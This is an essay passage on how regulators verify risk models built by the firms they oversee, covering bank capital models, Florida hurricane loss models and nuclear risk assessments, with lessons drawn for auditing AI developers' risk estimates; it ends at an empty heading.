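A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators set a minimum, and since the late 1990s they have let large banks calculate much of it with risk models that the banks build and a supervisor examines and approves. The standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members turn them into national law. Under the committee's *Credit risk* (2026), banks with supervisory approval may use their own estimates to calculate the requirement for each loan.

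The main estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to pay within the next year. A formula turns it into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the weighted loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, work through a typical German company loan. With a 0.38% probability of default the risk weight is 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 requires

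€100 × 0.65 × 0.08 = €5.20

If the bank had put the probability at 0.54%, it would have needed about €6.10 of capital. Under the simpler standard approach, which gives most companies a fixed weight of 100%, it would have needed €8. Banks supply the estimate themselves, and they gain from a low one because they generally regard capital as expensive.

The bank is like the developer in the invented AI example, and the supervisor is like an auditor who takes part in agreeing the model. Probably no other industry has let companies' own models determine a legal requirement for so long and on such a scale. Banks have used models of trading losses to calculate their capital requirements since the end of 1997 and models of loan losses since 2007, and many banks have more than 100 models. Researchers with access to supervisors' records have since done much of the work a verifier would do.

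Banks have far more data on their risks than AI developers do. They see a profit or loss on their trading every day, and thousands of their borrowers default every year. Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data among the main reasons AI risk is so uncertain. Bank supervisors can also examine a bank's models uninvited, refuse to approve them or demand more capital, and AI auditors lack these legal powers. If agreed models went wrong under these conditions, AI developers and auditors have little reason to expect better results.

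### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

Each day, a bank estimates a trading loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed a correct model's estimates 2.5 times a year on average. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count these breaches over the past year. They place the model in a green zone if there were up to four, a yellow zone if there were five to nine, and a red zone if there were ten or more.

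If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches under a correct model is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four breaches this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any one year.

If a model's estimate holds on only 98% of days, the same calculation uses 0.02 in place of 0.01. The model has twice as many breaches as it should, but it still stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these probabilities for several levels of accuracy.

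| Days the estimate really covers | Green (0–4 breaches) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose three zones, green, yellow and red, because no single cut-off would catch most of the bad models without rejecting many good ones. In the yellow zone, the supervisor asks the bank for more information and usually raises its capital requirement in steps. Under the current rules, the bank multiplies its risk figure by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 after a fifth breach and by 2 in the red zone.

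These steps cancel most of what a bank gains from a low risk estimate, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose that daily results follow a normal distribution and that a bank understates all its risk figures by about 12%, which lowers its coverage from 99% to 98%. Its multiplier, averaged over the possible numbers of breaches, would be about 1.66, compared with 1.53 for an honest bank, and its capital requirement would still be about 4% lower. A supervisor could close that gap by investigating the model, but in more than four years out of ten the bank would have too few breaches to prompt an investigation.

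More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a supervisor who used the Committee's rule for setting the boundary would start to question a model at 15 breaches, and the 98% model would pass only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank may have changed both the model and what it trades.

The back-test counts breaches without regard to their size, so a loss just above the estimate has the same effect as one ten times larger. It also assumes that one day's breach doesn't make another more likely, although losses tend to come together in a crisis. The daily result needs a careful definition too, because fees from customers can hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day can create losses that the model wasn't built to predict. The Committee requires banks to compare the estimate both with actual results and with what would have happened if they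 had held the previous evening's positions, and it uses the higher count of breaches. The parties to an AI risk model would similarly need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before seeing the records.

Loan models are harder to test in this way because the safest borrowers rarely default. By the 3/n bound, a bank needs about 6,000 loans without a default in a year to support a claim that the probability of default is below 0.05%. Few banks have that many loans to very safe companies.

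### German banks and the same borrower

When Germany introduced the new rules in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks in Behn and colleagues' sample applied to use their own models for loans. These were mostly the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans in the sample. Supervisors examined the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans in approved portfolios and others in portfolios still awaiting approval. It reported a probability of default for both, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital.

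This delay created something close to an experiment. Suppose a company borrows from two banks. The first bank's loan is in an approved portfolio, while the second's is in one still awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but only the first saves capital by giving a lower estimate. Behn and colleagues compared such pairs from 2008 to 2012 and found that estimates were 22–29% lower where they affected capital. At the typical estimate, that cuts the capital requirement by roughly an eighth or more.

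The models also underestimated defaults in the approved portfolios in every year of the study. For portfolios still awaiting approval, the predictions were about right or slightly too high. The error was worst for the borrowers that banks rated safest. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did. Using actual default rates for all the approved loans would have raised the capital requirement for their unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

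Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for three years, and they held back models that performed poorly. The approved models were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default, so a validator who tests only the ranking will miss the problem.

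Supervisors also looked at each model separately, and a few hundred borrowers produce too few defaults to distinguish a biased model from bad luck. With 50,000 borrowers, by contrast, a bank that predicts a default rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 2.6% expects 900 defaults and gets 1,300. Defaults rise together in a recession, so even that gap is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if borrowers defaulted independently, but Behn and colleagues found the gap during the recovery as well. A verifier who can compare several developers' models may similarly notice a bias that nobody could detect by reviewing one model alone.

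### Did the banks do it deliberately?

Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital. The bias was larger at banks with more to gain, such as those with little capital to spare and those that depended heavily on lending. Banks also charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew these loans were at least as risky. But interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample, and a bank can charge more for reasons other than risk.

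Honest estimates could produce this bias through what economists call the winner's curse. The bank with the most optimistic estimate of a company's risk offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the records contain too many optimistic estimates, just as shopping for a credit rating favors optimistic ratings. This fits the finding that the bias came mainly from new lending. In 2009, estimates for model-approach loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for those made in the year before it. Banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for old loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, perhaps because supervisors would have seen it.

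Another possibility is that approval made the models too rigid, because a bank that overrode its model too often would attract the supervisor's attention. If so, capital requirements should have matched losses more closely at banks with more freedom. They matched less closely at banks that could estimate how much they would lose after a default as well as how likely a default was. This counts against rigidity as the main cause, although there was not enough data on this point for a full statistical test.

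The explanation matters for punishing a bank, but much less for deciding how far to trust the figure.

### Shared loans and identical portfolios

A US study found a similar pattern, so the German results may not be peculiar to Germany. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used loans of at least $20 million made jointly by several banks. Each bank reports its own probability of default for the same borrower at the same time. The data cover 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

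One bank's risk estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Each percentage point less in a bank's main capital ratio went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the other lenders'. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about.

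Plosser and Santos tested several other explanations for the link between low capital and low risk estimates. One was that some banks might be more relaxed about risk, and so both hold little capital and give low estimates, but the link remained when each bank was compared with itself over time. Another was that banks might take part only in loans they feel optimistic about, a version of the winner's curse. But the link was if anything stronger among banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have less choice about taking part. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as one would expect if those banks had left relevant information out of their reports.

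The study has no data on which estimates were right, so it shows that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their peers, but not that they understated it. Some of the banks were also still in a trial run, when their models did not yet set their capital. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found it among the riskier ones. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since the US study measures bias in percentage points and much of the German one uses proportions. Still, the incentive explanation deserves some caution, because both research teams say it predicts their results even though those results are opposite.

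The Basel Committee asked banks to model the same imaginary portfolios, so that differences between their real loans and trades could not affect the results. Fifteen international banks took part in the trading exercise that the Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* reported in January 2013. The capital requirements for one diversified portfolio ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. About a quarter of that gap arose because supervisors had given banks different multipliers, and most of the rest came from the banks' modelling choices. In a second round later that year, the Committee found that the variation usually grew as the positions became more complex.

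These results show how much room banks had to hide risk, but they aren't evidence that banks did so, because no bank's capital depended on the imaginary portfolio. A bank that can defend any figure between €13 million and €34 million can choose a low one without breaking a rule. The Committee warns that imaginary portfolios reveal potential variation, and that the variation for real portfolios may be smaller.

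A similar exercise for loans suggested the problem was serious but limited. The Committee reported in July 2013 that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in their loans. The rest could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points, though for most banks the effect was within one point.

### A halved estimate at JPMorgan

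By early 2012, an investment office of the US bank JPMorgan Chase had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. In January, the office exceeded its limit on estimated daily losses. At the end of that month, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model, and the office's estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office well within its limit, and its traders kept adding to the position, which lost the bank at least $6.2 billion.

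JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the analyst who built the new model had never developed one like it before and reported to the trader who had asked for it. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 4% to 5%, the correct result is 1 ÷ 4.5, or 22%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. The mistake halved the rate movements used in the model, although the investigators couldn't determine exactly how much of the fall in the estimate it caused.

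The bank had a separate group to review models. That group was under pressure to finish quickly, accepted a back-test that covered too little data, and knew about some of the spreadsheet problems. It did not compare the new model's results with the old one's because it assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. Someone who ran both models on the same positions and asked why the estimate had halved might have found the faulty formula within days.

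In March 2013, a US Senate subcommittee concluded that the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had failed to question a new model that sharply lowered the reported risk.

The faulty model did not cause the losses by itself. Even the old model's estimate of $132 million described one bad day in ordinary markets, while the bank lost billions over months in a position too large to sell. But the old model had triggered a warning, and the bank replaced the model instead of reducing the position. In the invented AI example, a developer that exceeds its tolerance at $280 million could likewise propose a model that it says is better and that gives $140 million. Whenever a model changes, a verifier should ask for the results from both the old and new versions, and look hardest at changes made just after a system has failed.

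### What "effective challenge" requires

US supervisors had already told banks how to prevent such failures. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. It said this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Nine months later, JPMorgan had a formal review group, but it had too little influence to insist on a delay. Requiring a bank to have reviewers, and checking that they had signed the right forms, would not show whether they ever stopped a model that the traders wanted. A record of how many models they had rejected or sent back, and what happened afterwards, would be better evidence.

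On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter principles that still cover validation and governance. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

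The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators consider these too new and fast-changing, and plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. Anyone who wants to borrow banking's rules for AI risk models therefore has to cite either a withdrawn document or a current one that excludes most of the systems in question. The older idea of effective challenge is still useful, because its three conditions apply as much to an outside verifier as to a bank's own staff.

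### Inspecting the models again

The European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national supervisors had approved. From 2016 to 2021 it re-examined many of them in 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings, some of them serious. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets, the total to which capital requirements apply, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models examined. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is about €22 billion of extra capital.

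The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models once they had fixed the problems. The review's results are strong evidence that a first approval isn't enough, since these models had all passed one. The results can't show that the corrected estimates are right, because that depends on defaults in later years. The review also took a huge effort from a supervisor that could demand any document. An AI verifier with a handful of staff and voluntary access could repeat only a small part of it.

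Common test portfolios cost much less and have become routine in Europe. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, compares banks' results on set portfolios, looks for outliers and asks national supervisors what they did about them. The EBA (2020) report on the 2019 exercise covers these steps for trading models. A similar test for AI would give several developers the same description of an imaginary system, including its test scores and safeguards, and ask each to estimate the added damage. Developers with unusually low estimates would have to explain them.

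The comparison has a weakness, because banks learn what their competitors report. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank might then report what it expects the others to report instead of its own best estimate. The banks' results would converge without becoming more accurate, and a bank with a correct but unusual model would appear to be wrong.

### Limiting how much a model can save

Supervisors can also limit the benefit of a low estimate without finding out who is right. Under the output floor that the Basel Committee agreed in December 2017, a bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standard approach. The total it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

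In the German data, the models required €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured loans to the borrowers that banks rated safest, while actual default rates implied €6.10. Applied to those loans alone, a floor of 72.5% of the standard €8 would have required €5.80, close to the €6.10. But the floor applies to a bank's total requirement. For the riskiest quarter of loans, the models required €13.50, well above the standard amount, and a bank could count that excess against the shortfall on its safest-looking loans. It could therefore meet the floor while badly underestimating the risk of those loans.

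Critics of the floor say it ignores useful information. Suppose one company has a 0.1% chance of default and another 2%, and neither has an outside credit rating, so the standard approach gives both a weight of 100%. A bank whose total is below the floor needs the same extra capital for either loan. The riskier company pays more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer lending to it. The rules before 2007 had the same fault, and regulators introduced internal models largely to correct it. Banks in countries such as Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands hold many mortgages with a history of very low losses, and they have objected that the floor makes them hold capital against risks they don't have.

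The objection is right about banks with accurate models, but it is weaker for the banking system as a whole, because the evidence from Germany suggests that much of what the models added was error in the banks' favour. The approved models did rank borrowers better, and a floor set well below the standard result preserves some of that advantage for banks that stay above it. A higher floor protects more against bias but gives up more accuracy, and nobody has shown that 72.5% is the best level.

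The Committee also set a minimum of 0.05% for the probability of default that a bank's model could assign to a company, and it stopped banks from estimating their own losses after a default for loans to large companies and other banks. Such limits work best where a bank has the least data.

For AI, a floor would need a standard estimate to compare with, and no regulator has one. Suppose one put the added damage from the invented system at $400 million a year. A floor of 72.5% would be $290 million, so the system would fail a tolerance of $250 million even if the developer had excellent evidence that the figure was $160 million. The developer would then gain nothing from better safeguards unless the standard estimate reflected them. But the developer and the auditor could no longer bring the figure under the tolerance by slightly lowering a few inputs.

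Regulators are introducing the floor slowly and unevenly. The EU began at 50% in 2025, moved to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, so the floor would not yet affect the bank with €60 billion in the example above. Britain planned to start in January 2027. Canada stopped raising its floor in 2025, at 67.5%. US regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of banks' own models for credit risk, but banks fought the plan and it never took effect in that form. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* finds material differences between the resulting national rules.

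The EU has also softened the floor until the end of 2032 for companies without an outside credit rating. When a bank calculates the floor, it can use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for such a company if the company's probability of default is no more than 0.5% according to the bank's own model. German banks' estimates had been least accurate for low-risk borrowers like these.

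## How are hurricane and nuclear risk models checked?

Thousands of borrowers default every year, so a bank supervisor can eventually tell whether a credit risk model was too optimistic. Hurricane and nuclear modellers may wait decades for such evidence. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between October 2005 and September 2016. US power reactors have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. Both fields have therefore developed ways to check a model without waiting for the disasters it covers.

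### Why Florida checks private hurricane models

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion in August 1992 and bankrupted several. Many had based their premiums on claims from decades with few severe storms in Florida. After Andrew they turned to private vendors, whose computer models generate thousands of imaginary hurricanes and estimate the damage each would do to the houses an insurer covers. The results supported much higher premiums, but the vendors kept their methods secret, so state officials had little basis for accepting or rejecting those premiums.

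In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge hurricane models. The law (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*) is meant to keep premiums from being excessive or inadequate. An insurer asking the state to approve its premiums must use methods the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. Vendors have a strong reason to cooperate, because their customers can't use an unaccepted model to get premiums approved.

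The commission does not help build the models, so its position resembles the verifier's in the invented AI example. The likely bias differs, because an AI developer gains from a low estimate of harm, while Florida homeowners worry that insurers and their vendors prefer a high one.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Six of the commission's 12 members serve because of other jobs they hold. They include the state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director and the head of Citizens, the state-backed insurer. The governor appoints a structural engineer. Florida's chief financial officer appoints the other five, who are an insurance company's actuary and four university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer design and meteorology.

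All five of those seats were vacant on 1 November 2025, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). Only seven members remained, the minimum for a vote, so one absence could have stopped a decision. Without a meteorologist or a statistician, the commission also has to rely more on its outside auditors to judge hurricane models.

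The commission publishes its standards and revises them every two years. They cover the modellers' qualifications, the weather, the statistics, the damage to buildings, the insurance calculations and the software. Vendors and insurers can propose changes, so the people under review have some influence over the rules. But they have to argue for those changes in public meetings, and the resulting standards apply to every vendor. A developer and an auditor who agree on an AI risk model between themselves don't have to defend it in public, and their agreement doesn't apply to other developers.

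The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and a "reliable" model as one that gives statistically similar results when run repeatedly, without known bias. Acceptance therefore means that experts found the methods sound. It can't confirm the predicted losses, because nobody knows the true long-run average loss.

### An audit at the vendor's office

Vendors had until 1 November 2026 to apply for review under the 2025 standards. Between January and April 2027, the commission's professional team will visit each vendor. The team has 11 specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. The state selects them and holds their contracts, so vendors do not pay their auditors.

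Before a visit, the team sends the vendor a letter listing the issues it wants to examine. On site, it reads code, checks data and supervises live runs of the model. The commission explains that live runs prevent a vendor from recalibrating the model just to produce desirable results. The vendor must also have available all the insurance claims data it has received since its last submission, which makes it harder to show the team only the claims that fit the model.

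These visits are short, partly because the team concentrates on what has changed since the last accepted version of the model, along with selected older parts. The commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) records four days with the vendor Verisk in March 2025 and one more on 3 April.

Florida's auditors may respond to a correction the vendor proposes, but may not tell the vendor how to fix a fault. METR had no such rule when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and it ended up assessing revisions made in response to its own comments. Florida's rule keeps the auditors from approving their own ideas, but it also deprives vendors of some useful advice.

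The vendor can remove trade secrets from the team's report and point out factual errors. If the two sides can't agree on a fact, the report presents it as the team's opinion. If they disagree about whether something is secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope, which state staff open at a closed meeting of the commission.

### Showing secrets to the people who vote

Florida's open-meeting law once barred the commission from holding closed sessions. Vendors would not describe their trade secrets in front of competitors, so commissioners had to rely on what the professional team had seen. In 2005 the legislature allowed the commission to discuss trade secrets in private.

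Only commissioners, their staff, the professional team and the vendor's people may attend the closed meeting. They have no access to phones or laptops, except for equipment needed for the meeting, and everyone but the vendor's people hands over their notes at the end. The state keeps a confidential recording. The commissioners then return to a public meeting, where the vendor explains how the model meets each standard and the commissioners vote by roll call. A model must win a majority on every standard to pass. The vendor can appeal only to the same commission.

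Homeowners, like METR's readers, still have to trust people who have seen evidence they can't see themselves. But for hurricane models, one group inspects the evidence and another, which includes a consumer advocate, votes on it.

### The same houses for every model

Every vendor must run its model on prescribed cases and report the results in a set of forms. Many of the forms use the same record of insured property, supplied by the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers after hurricanes. The vendor reports expected losses for each postal area, the losses that past hurricanes would cause if they struck today's buildings, and the size of rare, very large losses. Like the imaginary portfolios that bank regulators use, a common record makes it easier to see which differences in the results come from the models.

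Other forms compare a model's results with claims that Citizens paid after real storms, or test how the results respond to changes in the inputs. One set checks basic logic, such as that an insurer's expected loss doesn't rise when a customer accepts a larger deductible. This kind of check doesn't require a record of disasters, and it would catch the language-model estimates of cyber risk that fell when the benchmark task became harder.

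If a model turns out to differ from the one the commission accepted, the vendor must report the difference without delay. If expected losses in any postal area change by more than 1%, the commission suspends the model immediately. In the invented AI example, lowering the number of attacks per group from 15 to 14.9 would reduce the added damage from $280 million to about $277 million, which is just over the limit. A 1% limit makes sense even for an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two, because its purpose is to show whether customers are using the model that the auditors reviewed.

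In October 2010 the commission suspended an accepted model from the vendor AIR because of a software error and ordered another audit, as the law firm Colodny Fass reported in *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Suspends Previously Approved AIR’s Hurricane Loss Model* (2010). Two years later another vendor, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), reported an error that changed losses by well under 1%. The commission still voted on every standard again before the corrected version replaced the old one, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Corrected RMS Model*. Both models had passed a full audit before these errors were reported, so audits miss some errors.

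### A five-year forecast that failed the audit

RMS had a more serious dispute with the commission in 2007, over a model that relied on expert judgement. Hurricanes had been more frequent since 1995, and RMS thought the average since 1900 understated the danger. In October 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina, it asked four climatologists to forecast US hurricane activity over the next five years. According to Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat Models*, RMS said it had given them detailed statistics and weighed their opinions, and that all four had approved the outcome. One of the four, Jim Elsner, later called some of the model's assumptions "actually unscientific".

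The professional team could not verify that RMS had used an acceptable method to elicit experts' views. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reports that the team's concerns included how RMS had chosen the experts and some of the questions it had asked them. RMS withdrew the model in May. In June, the commission accepted a revised version that used the average since 1900, as PropertyCasualty360 reported in *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007).

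RMS complained that the standards lagged behind the science. The complaint was fair, because a rule that requires the long-run average excludes even good forecasts of change. Consumer groups replied that such forecasts had raised expected losses by up to 90% in some areas, based on evidence that many scientists doubted.

No hurricane hit Florida in the five years from 2006 to 2010, but this settles less than it seems to. Suppose the long-run average is 0.6 hurricanes a year and the experts expected 30% more. The chance of five years without one is

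e^(−0.6 × 5) ≈ 5% at the long-run average

e^(−0.78 × 5) ≈ 2% at the higher rate

The quiet years were therefore about two and a half times as likely under the old average as under the forecast, which is some evidence against the forecast but far from proof. There was a stronger case against the elicitation, and auditors could make it without waiting five years.

The commission's decision also had a limited effect. RMS told insurers to keep using the five-year version to manage their risks and to use the accepted one for compliance in Florida, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fla. OKs EQECAT, AIR, Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007). Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could still set their prices with the five-year version. St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, argued that the five-year forecast did more damage to the finances of US property insurance than Katrina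 had. An AI developer could similarly show a verifier one risk model and use another to make its decisions.

### How far accepted models still disagree

Models that pass the same audit can still disagree. Soon after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, three companies with accepted models estimated insured losses at about $67 billion (RMS), about $63 billion (Karen Clark & Company) and $42–57 billion (Verisk). Part of the gap arose because Verisk left out the cost of lawsuits. These estimates were for a storm whose path and strength were already known, while forecasting long-run losses also requires estimating how often such storms will come.

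The state catastrophe fund has dealt with disagreement between models by combining their results. In 2011 it gave the most weight to models with similar results and much less to outliers, its chief operating officer said in Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011). Suppose four models predict average losses of $4.0, $4.2, $4.3 and $6.5 billion a year. Their simple average is $4.75 billion, but weighting the outlier at 10% and the others at 30% each lowers it to $4.4 billion. This protects the fund from one faulty model, but it assumes that the majority is right, although all the vendors base their models on the same small set of storms.

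For 2026, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund averages the results of the Verisk and Moody's models (Moody's now owns RMS). This gives expected losses of $4.8 billion a year on $3.8 trillion of property. The average doesn't show how far apart the two models' results were.

Florida also paid universities to build a public model, which had cost nearly $2.7 million by 2007. Regulators can use it as a challenger model, independent of the private modelling companies, to check an insurer's figures. Insurers can also pay to use it. It goes through the same review as the private models. It initially failed to win certification in 2007 but was later accepted, and the commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) records a three-day audit of its latest version. An executive at RMS, a competitor, claimed in 2007 that the public model predicted higher losses than any other. If he was right, using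 it would not have pushed premiums down.

Some model users outside Florida also rely on the commission's work. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association uses four private models but has not directly verified their accuracy. It relied on the vendors' documentation and their submissions to Florida, according to its *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026). Relying on Florida's review saves money, but the commission accepts models only for home insurance in Florida. People could likewise rely on an AI verifier's finding for uses that the verifier never examined.

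### The reactor study that understated its uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have even fewer past disasters to study. They mainly use probabilistic risk assessment, which starts with a possible failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. The *Reactor Safety Study*, completed in 1975 by a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full study of this kind. It analyzed two plants and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

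The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method as a major advance but said it could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. It believed the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause.

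A simple example shows why common causes matter. Suppose a plant has two backup generators and each fails to start 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a flood, the result is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.045² ≈ 0.7%

or nearly three times as high. The modeller may have excellent data on each generator and still get the answer badly wrong, because joint failures are too rare to measure well.

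In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, in the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its method had therefore identified an important kind of accident, even though the NRC did not trust its overall estimate.

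Experience since then hasn't settled the total either. The US record is one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of that is about 20% whether the true rate is one per 20,000 reactor-years or one per 2,000, so the record can't be used to choose between those rates.

### Peer review and the regulator's own models

The NRC gradually returned to risk assessment, but with more review. An operator that wants to use its assessment to justify a change, such as more time to repair a pump, can follow the agency's Regulatory Guide 1.200. The guide endorses, with some exceptions, a standard written by two engineering societies. Like Florida's standards, it sets out what a model must include and how modellers should support it, but doesn't prescribe the result.

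A team of specialists who did not work on the model compares it with the standard, usually over about a week at the plant, and records its findings. The operator must then resolve each finding or show that it doesn't affect the decision. The review lets the NRC's staff concentrate on the assumptions that matter most instead of examining the whole model again. The weakness is that many reviewers come from other power companies or from consultancies that serve them. They understand the plants, and an accident anywhere would hurt their employers, but they may need a favourable review themselves one day.

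As a further check, the NRC has its own risk model of every operating US plant. Idaho National Laboratory maintains these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models for the agency. When inspectors find a fault at a plant, NRC analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage. The agency rates the fault green if the increase is below one in a million a year, white if it is up to one in 100,000, yellow if it is up to one in 10,000, and red if it is higher.

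Suppose a faulty pump matters only in a situation that arises three times in 10,000 years. The NRC assumes that operators would fail to restore cooling by hand 10% of the time, and the company says 2%:

NRC: 0.0003 × 0.10 = 3 in 100,000 a year, or yellow

Company: 0.0003 × 0.02 = 6 in a million a year, or white

The two models differ only in how they treat the operators, so the discussion can focus on evidence about the operators, such as training records and the time available. The NRC decides, but the company can present its case at a formal meeting and later appeal within the agency.

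The company sometimes persuades the agency to change its rating. In March 2013 a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, killing a worker and cutting off outside power to one reactor. The NRC gave that reactor a preliminary rating of red, then a final rating of yellow after the operator, Entergy, presented its own evidence. Outsiders could see both ratings and how much the NRC had changed its assessment.

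The NRC's models are not fully independent. They rely on information from the plants, and analysts have compared them with the operators' own models and corrected differences. This removes mistakes, but it also means that later agreement between the models is weaker evidence that they are right. Their main benefit is that the NRC can do its own calculation without waiting for the operator's.

### Reviewers who watch the experts at work

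Earthquakes are among the hardest dangers to model for a reactor because the largest may be thousands of years apart. In the 1980s, two major studies asked experts about earthquakes in the eastern United States and reached very different estimates for the same sites. In one of them, a single expert's views greatly influenced the average. For example, if four experts expect a damaging shock once in 100,000 years and a fifth expects it once in 2,000, the average rate is about once in 9,000 years.

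The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to resolve the problem, reported in 1997 that many of the pitfalls were more procedural than scientific. Its method gives people separate roles. Some supply data, and others argue for a particular theory. Evaluators must set aside their own favourite theories and weigh all the defensible ones. A small team then turns these judgements into a model and takes responsibility for it. Unlike Cooke's method, the SSHAC method doesn't score experts on questions with known answers.

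The committee described four levels of effort. At the two highest, a panel of reviewers follows the project from the start but doesn't choose the numbers. The reviewers attend a workshop on the data, another where scientists defend competing theories, and a third where the team presents its early results. They comment in writing along the way, and at the end they state whether the team followed the procedure and captured the full range of defensible views.

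The main advantage of involving reviewers early is that problems can still be fixed. Florida's auditors examined RMS's expert panel long after it had met, when nobody could change the questions or invite different people. A reviewer who had seen the invitation list and draft questions beforehand could have objected while RMS could still change them. In SaferAI's March 2025 pilot, two of the seven specialists who answered every question had misunderstood one. An observer in the room might have noticed this before they gave their final answers.

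Reviewers who spend years with a project may become less independent, and they will find it hard to reject a result their own comments helped shape. The procedure is also slow and expensive, and it doesn't end disputes. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the Swiss nuclear plants covered by a study of this kind, argued in 2005 that the study's way of combining experts' views had exaggerated the danger. He had an interest in a lower estimate, but he could make a detailed case because the study's reasoning was documented.

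### How much of this would work for AI?

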